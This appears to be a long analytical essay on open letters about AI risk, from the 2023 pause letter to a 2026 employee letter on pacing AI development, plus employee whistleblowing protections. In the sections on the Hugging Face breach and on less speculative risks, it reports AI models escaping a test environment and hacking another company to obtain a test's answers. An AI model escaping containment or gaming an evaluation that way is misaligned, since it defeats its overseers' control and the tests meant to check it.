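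Baeza-Yates disagreed with the letter's request and its reasons, but he said that "given the main signatories" it could have a public impact. The other signers made his own signature seem more worthwhile, though they did not change his mind about AI. This is only one man's account, but it is more direct evidence of influence than the order of names on a list.

The Center for AI Safety recruited company leaders as well as scientists. *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* (ABC) reported that the center released the statement after convincing major industry players to make their concerns public. HOLO calls this a "coming-out" for some of them, because they had previously voiced these concerns only in private. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared on the list together, so none of them had to be the only chief executive warning about his own product.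 Outsiders do not know who agreed first, or whether any of them signed on the condition that the others did too.

The Future of Life Institute sought signers from well outside the AI field for its superintelligence statement. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* mentions a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the rapper will.i.am among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Celebrities attract coverage, and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince before the scientist. His signature is not evidence about whether engineers could control a superintelligence. But unlike a list of computer scientists, this list shows that the concern crosses party lines, because it includes both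 Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

False names damaged the pause letter just as it appeared. Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the press embargo ended, but both signatures were fake, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Pirate Wires for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Altman's signature would have been major news, since he would have been calling on his own company to stop. The list also included China's president, Xi Jinping, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun publicly said that he did not support the letter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'*.

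The institute blamed an early leak, saying people had maliciously added names before it was ready to publish the letter widely. It then tightened its checks. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 signatures within two months, well above the count the institute later displayed. The removal of unverified names may explain part of the gap.

Fake names are especially harmful at the top of a list. Some people may sign because they trust those names, and once the fakes are exposed, readers have reason to doubt the genuine signatures. In the online discussion *FLI open letter*, one commenter estimated that checking emails would delay prominent signatures by 6 to 48 hours. That could matter if letters, like the British petitions, gain most of their support on the first day, but an organiser who recruits prominent signatories in advance can check their names before launch. The Center for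 AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact.

Critics also questioned the motives behind the pause letter. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a halt at GPT-4's level would mainly stop OpenAI and give other companies, including many that employed signers, time to catch up. A halt would have had this effect, at least at first, whatever the signers intended. According to TIME, there were reports around the time of the extinction statement that Musk was about to found his own AI company.

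### Researchers who refused

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose influential paper on the dangers of large language models the letter had cited as evidence. In a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking. But they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to imagined risks and away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also thought describing software as a mind makes it easier to forget that the companies building it are responsible for what it does. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the people most affected by AI systems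 to have a say.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. The letter warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda, but they argued that the hard part for propagandists is getting people to read false stories, not writing them. They worried more about careless use, and pointed out that the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool. They added that a pause on new models would do nothing about harm from existing ones. They also expected exaggerated fears to help AI companies by making their products look more powerful and giving them a reason to keep outside researchers away from their models.

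The extinction statement drew similar objections. An essay in Scientific American listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care as the real dangers of AI.

The organisers replied that people can worry about both. The Future of Life Institute called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive" and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against current harms. Hendrycks said the world had to address immediate risks while preparing for worse ones.

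One objection to warnings of extinction is that they push out other concerns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which such warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the warnings make individuals care less about other problems. The review cautions that the result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. These are more clearly limited, since an official who works on extinction has less time for problems such as housing discrimination.

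*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the claim that talk of extinction created the hype about AI. ChatGPT may have caused both the hype and the talk of extinction, by attracting investment and making people fear where it would lead. But the paper accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

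Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that the letter's signers and critics agreed more than their public dispute implied. Many signers were worried about the same harms that critics accused the letter of neglecting. The two groups disagreed largely about tactics, especially about whether a flawed letter from a controversial organiser was still worth signing for the attention it would bring.

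Some of the risks have become less speculative since 2023. In 2026, several developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins were both a security problem of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan wanted people to focus on and a small loss of control of the kind the pause letter warned about. They do not show that extinction is likely, but they make it harder to separate real risks from imaginary ones.

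### What happened after each letter

No major developer announced a six-month pause after the March 2023 letter. The Future of Life Institute pointed instead to what other organisations did in the week of the launch. The Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI. The institute said UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states. It made these claims within days of publication, and the other organisations may well have planned their moves beforehand.

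*Statement on AI Extinction* had a more modest aim. Its organisers said in it that they hoped to make it more acceptable to discuss extreme risks from AI in public. The heads of three leading laboratories signed it, which made it harder to dismiss the concern as one held only by outsiders. The statement may have helped bring about the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit that November, but so may the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had alarmed many officials and scientists before anyone signed.

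No prohibition on superintelligence had followed by the end of 2026, and the White House accord of that September leaves companies free to pursue it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The 2025 statement may have encouraged some of them to sign, but a year of advances in AI could equally have done so.

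The pause letter may have had an effect even though no pause followed. Measuring that effect would require comparing what developers did with what they would have done without the letter. If a company had planned to start a training run in June but waited until September because of the letter, outsiders would have seen only a new model arriving somewhat later than planned. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed that they had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster.

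The letter could also have had the opposite effect. Investors who read that laboratories were close to building minds that might replace humanity may have decided to invest more. Here too, dated internal documents would help show which effect the letter had.

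## How an employee letter reveals what colleagues think

A letter from employees can change what they believe about one another, whatever effect it has on the government or company it addresses. Before it appears, a researcher who worries about the pace of AI has no reliable way to find out how many of her colleagues share the worry, but afterwards she can look up the names of those who signed.

### Why people misjudge their colleagues

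Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view but each believes that most of the others hold another. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found an example among Princeton University students in 1993. On average, the students thought they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student was, which can't be right. They knew their own doubts but could judge everyone else only by their behavior. Employees of an AI company mostly see each other building the next model, so an engineer may take her colleagues' long hours as a sign that they are content, even though her own long hours don't mean that she is.

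In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described the behaviour that sustains such mistakes. He called it preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what you want because of the social pressure you believe you are under. In Kuran's account, someone deciding what to say in public weighs the effect on the outcome, the effect on their reputation, and the discomfort of hiding what they think. One voice rarely changes the outcome, so the decision usually depends on the other two. Everyone who hides a view makes it look rarer than it is, and so riskier for the next person to express. Kuran used this to explain why Eastern Europe's 1989 revolutions surprised even the dissidents. Many people had opposed their governments in private, and once enough of them showed it, others found it safe to do the same.

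### What a public list adds to private talk

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate because they create common knowledge. He also argued that a company whose product appeals to people only if others buy it has reason to pay extra for a Super Bowl ad, because each viewer knows that millions of others are watching.

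Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work at the same laboratory. Each is worried about how fast it is moving, but would say so at a staff meeting only if certain that the other two would speak up too. They talk privately in pairs, so each learns that the other two are worried. Still, nobody speaks up at the meeting, because Ana doesn't know that Ben and Chloe have talked. For all she knows, Ben thinks Chloe is content and will therefore keep quiet himself, so Ana keeps quiet too. Ben and Chloe are in the same position.

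Ben could tell Ana about his conversation with Chloe. But Ben doesn't know that Ana and Chloe have talked, so he can't count on Chloe, and Ana can't count on him. Another private message would resolve that doubt but leave somebody unsure who had received it. A page with all three names, which each of them reads knowing that the others read it too, removes all these doubts at once. Real people will often speak up when the odds are good, even if they aren't certain, so private conversations can still help.

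Publishing the names together also removes the risk of going first. Ana can tell an organiser to print her name only if Ben's and Chloe's appear beside it, and if either of them declines, her employer need not find out that she offered. In Granovetter's group of 100, open signing stopped at one name when one person's threshold rose from 1 to 2. An organiser who privately collected promises to "sign if at least this many others do" would still get all 100 signatures, because everyone's condition is met if they all sign. People who make these promises have to trust the organiser, who will hold a list of names that some employers would like to see.

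### The letter of 28 July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* is only a few sentences long. It starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, which might let capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signers ask the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would allow the world "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

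Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped shape the language, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Staff passed the petition around before the public could read it. According to The AI Daily Brief, a post on X first revealed that it was circulating in the laboratories, and Stan credits Bloomberg with the first news report. A copy of the list that a reader saved from *Pacing the Frontier* on launch day already had 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. An OpenAI employee known online as roon reported signing under a real name and said the organisers decided that the pseudonym was "cooler".

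The count was 1,224 a day later. The programmer Simon Willison soon recorded 1,324, and the total later reached 1,386. About 82 percent of those 1,386 people had signed by the end of launch day, probably because the organisers had recruited many of them beforehand.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge "about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in the United States and at the various laboratories see that all the others also think they need to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, doubted that the world could negotiate a slowdown in time but thought that showing broad agreement was a valuable step.

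These comments show that some signers meant to create common knowledge, but not that staff had misjudged one another beforehand. To establish that, someone would have had to ask employees before the letter what they thought and what they guessed their colleagues thought. It seems unlikely that staff at Anthropic were widely unaware of one another's views, since the company had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Such ignorance is more plausible between rival companies, whose staff have fewer chances to talk openly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was glad that "this is consensus across labs".

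The letter changed some outsiders' views. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, took it as evidence of more support than he had expected. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose wisely, largely because of the letter. An anonymous signer at Anthropic complained that politicians still suspect talk of AI's capabilities is marketing, when the debate inside the companies is whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or four.

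### How many signed at each company

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, worked out signing rates on the evening of the launch. He counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, and took employee numbers from LinkedIn. The last column comes from the copy of the list saved that day.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Signing rate | Signers who withheld their names |
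|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | About a quarter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Under a fifth |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | About a third |
| All of these | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% | About a quarter |

The signature counts look accurate. The saved copy lists 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. It differs slightly from those counts, but the differences are consistent with a list that was still growing that day.

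The LinkedIn figures are much less reliable. They leave out employees without a profile and include former employees who haven't updated their profiles, as well as contractors who list the company as their employer. The rate for Google also appears to use only DeepMind's staff as the denominator, although the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Dividing by everyone who works at Google would give a far lower rate.

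Anthropic's lead is still too large for errors in the LinkedIn counts to explain. If Anthropic's count is about right, OpenAI's would have to be almost three times the true number for the two companies to have the same rate. The gap between OpenAI and Google is less certain, because it would disappear if Google's count were about 70 percent too high.

The signing rates give a minimum for support at each company, but they are a poor measure of total support. Where 4 percent signed, the other 96 percent didn't necessarily disagree. The employee totals include recruiters and sales staff, and there is no record of how many employees saw the letter before it came out. According to thezvi, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and far more than 4 percent of the best-known names signed.

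### What employers did to the cost of signing

An Anthropic employee could safely sign, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, as had several of his co-founders, including Chris Olah and Jack Clark. Two of OpenAI's research leaders, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, also signed. At Google, the most senior signatories were DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on safety and alignment. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed as well.

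Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Signing rates are highest where the chief executive signed, lower where the company endorsed the letter without its chief executive among the leading signers, and lowest at Google. That fits the idea that approval from above makes signing easier. But people who worry about AI may also be more likely to join Anthropic, so its staff might have had the highest rate even if their bosses had kept silent.

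The pattern of anonymity is less clear. Google's signers withheld their names most often, as one would expect given that Google had said nothing. Yet under a fifth of Meta's 62 signers did so, although Meta had said nothing either, and a quarter of Anthropic's withheld theirs even though their chief executive's name was near the top of the list. Employees who feared their employer most may not have signed at all, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. An anonymous signature still adds to the count, but it doesn't help a colleague who is waiting to see a name she trusts.

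Approval from above also makes each signature less informative. Suppose that at a company whose leaders approve of a letter, 12 percent of worried employees sign it, and 6 percent of unworried employees sign to side with their boss. A signature there only doubles the odds that the signer is worried. At another company, whose leaders are silent, 3 percent of the worried employees sign and 0.3 percent of the others. Fewer people sign, but each signature multiplies the odds by ten. Kuran's preference falsification can thus inflate support for a letter as well as hide it. Nobody has the real figures for Anthropic and Google that would show how much this matters. Employees who feel safe supporting a letter at first may also still lose their jobs. One of the letter's promoters was later out of work, though that alone doesn't show that the letter was the reason.

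The most conspicuous absence was xAI, Elon Musk's company. The organisers may have had no contacts there, the staff may have disagreed, or each worried employee may have been waiting for a colleague to go first. We can't tell pluralistic ignorance from real disagreement when nobody has signed. Only 18 of the launch-day signers worked outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so the letter provided very little evidence of opinion at Chinese developers, whose views Klingner most needed to hear.

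### The means to slow down, not a slowdown

Seventy of the launch-day signers left a public comment. They had signed the same request for strikingly different reasons.

| Question | One signer | Another signer |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI already moving too fast? | Not dangerously yet, but it could within a couple of years (Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic) | Yes, and the pace is frightening (Max Kaufmann, Anthropic) |
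| Could slowing down do harm? | Yes, more harm than good if done carelessly (Danny Sawyer, Google) | There is nothing to lose if everyone slows down (Luke Bennett, Anthropic) |
| How far should restraint go? | The tools should not be expansive or excessive (Joshua Achiam, OpenAI) | The world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban (Micah Carroll, OpenAI) |
| Who should act first? | The laboratories, voluntarily (John Schulman, Thinking Machines) | Governments, with binding rules now (Francesca Surraco, Anthropic) |
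| What about China? | The United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance (Dylan Moore, OpenAI) | China wants to cooperate on safety, so work with it (Michael Thiessen, Google) |

Most of the people in the middle column would not have signed a letter demanding a slowdown. They could sign this one because it calls only for the ability to slow down. Someone who puts the chance of ever needing a slowdown at 10 percent would oppose one today, but should still want the tools if having them in an emergency is worth more than ten times what they cost to develop. A colleague who puts the chance at 90 percent has even more reason to want them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they don't want a pause.

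The decision to sign is harder for anyone who thinks a government or a company might misuse the tools the letter requests, but some accepted that risk. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "conflicted", because he is wary both of what governments might do with AI and of regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thinks many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands, but he signed because he expects a mechanism invented in a crisis to be worse.

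According to thezvi, the organisers also gained signatures by writing "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and by not describing the full extent of the danger. He noted that many opponents ignored the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down. Some reporters ignored it too. Gold began an article for CNN by stating that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Careful drafting reduces the risk, but a signer who wanted only the option to slow down could still be reported as supporting a slowdown.

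### Did the Hugging Face breach move everyone?

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills. More than a thousand people signed the letter, and they may have done so because this frightened them, without considering what their colleagues thought.

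Some signers were certainly thinking of the breach. Walker Smith, an engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in his comment. An OpenAI employee who signed wrote online that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought. Altman, who did not appear among the leading signers, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

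But Smith is the only one of the 70 commenters who mentions the breach. Many of the others write about competition between companies or the speed of progress, and several describe how much of their own work AI now does. The letter itself is about automated research and does not mention hacking. Concern about automated research predates the breach. When Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, it also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Axios traces the pressure for government action back to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost twenty years.

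Anthropic's staff also signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's models were responsible for the breach. If fear of the breach had been the only reason to sign, one might expect the strongest response at OpenAI. But Anthropic's staff may have been more worried to begin with, so this comparison can't settle whether signers influenced each other. It is still hard in general to separate influence from a shared cause.

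The breach probably affected the timing and size of the response, but wasn't the source of the idea. It may have brought in people who were already close to signing. They all knew about the breach, but could only guess what their colleagues had concluded from it. If many people had agreed to sign before 21 July, the breach mattered less than its timing suggests.

### Critics, companies and governments respond

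Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, welcomed the letter but thought it far too soft. Its first sentence calls a dramatically better future possible but "not guaranteed", when, he said, experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90. He argued that nobody would keep a bridge open on such odds. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" let readers picture models breaking out of test environments when signers meant something much worse. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

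Thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and justified, because the word "stop" would have put off many signers. He believes the organisers were about as candid as they could be without losing signatures. He may well be right, but nobody tried a blunter version on a sample of staff, so his view rests on his judgement of the people involved.

The policy analyst Tim Fist pointed out that the letter neither describes how an intervention would work nor provides evidence that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz replied that a letter with enough detail to guide legislation would have had fewer signers, which would also apply to much of the other criticism. One reader of the blog doubted that the signers had picked the right target. He argued that employees have leverage over their own managers, as OpenAI's staff showed when they pressed the board to reinstate Altman, but that physicists who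 signed letters against nuclear weapons had little influence on governments.

The companies' endorsements committed them to little. Anthropic supported the petition and cited its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said development would need to be paced "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company promised in these statements to slow anything down, and their chief executives did not make more demanding promises until September.

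Nolan reports that when the letter appeared, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting powerful models with few published rules. It had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one model, and Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls. The letter's phrase about "building on" existing work to monitor releases seems meant to present its request as a continuation of what the administration was already doing. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

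Those officials disagreed among themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, often pushed for closer scrutiny of AI, while the investor David Sacks, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg urged the president to leave the industry mostly alone. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk also persuaded Trump to hold back a plan for an industry-funded regulator. Meta's chief scientist had signed a request for government help in pacing AI while his chief executive was lobbying against tighter oversight.

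State politicians were more receptive. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued on 3 September, describes the summer's incidents as "a warning shot to us all" and calls on the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing among themselves, much as Schulman had wanted.

In mid-September, Trump said the only AI regulation the country needs is a "strong and smart president". He was responding to later calls from some lawmakers and chief executives for a coordinated slowdown, not to the July letter. The accord he signed with six companies at the end of September does not address the letter signers' request for pacing tools.

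## How whistleblowing gains or loses support

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so with more than a thousand others, and at Anthropic their chief executive signed too. Whistleblowers usually act with far fewer people. They are current or former employees who tell the public, or someone who can act, about a danger or wrongdoing that their employer would prefer to keep private. Companies can promise not to punish them, and legislatures can make that promise enforceable, but employees also judge the risk of speaking up by what happened to the last person who did.

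### What an employee weighs before speaking

An engineer who thinks her company is about to do something dangerous has to judge how serious the danger is and whether telling anyone would help. Both judgments are hard at an AI company, because the harm she fears may be years away and her managers may already share her worry and be going ahead anyway.

An AI employee who speaks out has a lot to lose. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which employees earn in stages and may not be able to sell for years. Her confidentiality agreement may forbid her to reveal the evidence that would make her warning convincing. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the risks AI employees fear may not be illegal yet. Her colleagues may admire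 her for speaking out, or they may think she is disloyal.

Suppose an employee would pay V to have someone act on her warning, and speaking out raises the chance of that by p. She thinks her employer will retaliate with probability q, in which case she loses L. Leaving aside her conscience, she should speak out if pV is greater than qL. If she has $2 million of equity and an even chance of losing it, pV has to exceed $1 million. If the company gives up its power to take the equity, and the most she can lose is a $400,000 salary, pV has to exceed only $200,000. A promise not to take equity can therefore lead employees to speak out even if they are no more alarmed than before.

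A second engineer who confirms the warning raises p, and may lower q because firing two people attracts more attention than firing one. If the company fires someone who spoke up, q rises for everyone who thinks they could be fired too.

### Retaliation and protection in other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the reward may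 not explain the whole gap.

Legal protection does not reliably prevent retaliation. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010, both after Congress had passed a law protecting government whistleblowers. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the Board's report, found that in both years about a third of those who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. Yet employees said that fear of the consequences mattered less to them than whether their agency would act on the report, so raising p may do more than lowering q.

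However, people's survey answers may not predict what they do. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people. They found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to people's intention to report than to actual reporting.

In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied actual complaints. They found that employees filed more safety complaints with the federal regulator when American states raised unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly but have little to do with how dangerous a particular workplace is, so this is better evidence that the cost of retaliation keeps people quiet. However, an AI researcher with valuable equity would hardly notice a change in unemployment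 benefits.

Public opinion also affects whether people report wrongdoing. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants could report a fraud and other people judged them. Expecting to be judged made participants more likely to report if the public could see the harm the fraud did, and less likely if it couldn't. By the same reasoning, an AI employee who warned of rogue models before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 had to explain a danger that few outsiders had seen, while one who warned afterwards could point to the breach as an example.

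None of these studies followed one workplace before and after its staff saw a colleague lose their job for speaking up. They support the view that retaliation deters people, but they don't show how much a single visible dismissal at an AI company would deter its other employees.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*) that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to reveal that it existed, so an employee deciding whether to sign could not easily learn what former colleagues had done.

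Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. Within about a week of Piper's report, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise in return. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for this, since the law offered little protection. The publicity around Kokotajlo's refusal made speaking out less risky for people who had signed.

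On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a frontier developer. In July 2026, under a fifth of the signers from OpenAI withheld their names from *Pacing the Frontier*. But that letter addressed the government and had OpenAI's endorsement, whereas the 2024 letter criticised the signers' own employers.

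"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published in 2024, asked AI companies to accept four principles to protect employees who raise concerns about risks. OpenAI responded that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Companies have since moved towards some of the principles.

| Request | Nearest steps since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no withholding of vested pay from critics | OpenAI released most former employees in May 2024; Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce old terms against people raising safety concerns |
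| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California has required large developers to run an anonymous internal channel since January 2026, but it need not lead to an independent body |
| A culture of open criticism, including in public, provided that trade secrets stay protected | OpenAI says it encourages such debate; three researchers it dismissed in 2026 say staff are now afraid |
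| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No known promise by a major developer |

The pattern fits how much each request would require a company to give up. A company loses little by dropping a non-disparagement clause that the press has already exposed. Under the fourth principle, it would have to let employees decide when its internal procedures have failed, and then let them publish its confidential information.

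Anthropic's change came about six weeks after OpenAI's. The company admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it had been removing them since the start of June. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI's example, to the letter or to the same bad publicity, and the dates are consistent with all three.

### Publishing the policy

A promise not to retaliate is of limited use to employees who can't find out what it covers. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. In its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute found that, of seven developers, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the reports about its terms for departing employees.

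That summer, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, led a campaign called Publish Your Policies. It asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then to publish evidence that the policies worked, such as how many reports they received and what happened to them. Publishing a policy mostly risks some embarrassment if the policy is weak. Publishing the evidence is more demanding because it would let outsiders compare what the company promises with what it does. Employees would benefit most from this evidence because it bears on whether anyone will act on a report, a factor that federal employees ranked above fear for themselves.

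Competition between companies could help such a campaign, because prospective employees can compare published policies. But the two best-known changes of 2024 followed public embarrassment, so there is little sign yet that companies publish better terms to attract staff.

### California's law and the bill in Congress

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If an employee proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and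 convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on a model's training data may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem, so it doesn't cover someone who goes to a journalist, posts on social media or talks to an outside safety organisation.

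A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting a security vulnerability or an "AI violation", which includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Many of the feared risks are legal, and this definition would protect people who report some of them. Unlike the law behind the health-care cases, the bill offers no reward.

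Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If it does not pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies. Grassley will lose his committee chair, but the bill also has Democratic supporters.

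### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in the second week of September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

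Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have started to vest. Unlike Kokotajlo, he therefore had little or nothing for the company to take back, though he gave up shares he would soon have earned. Having no vested equity also made him more credible, because nobody could say he was talking up AI to raise the value of his own shares.

He didn't accuse Anthropic of a hidden violation. Mint reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what it would do as the pressure grew. He mainly disclosed that his colleagues building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff chat, "Jacob took the group chat public".

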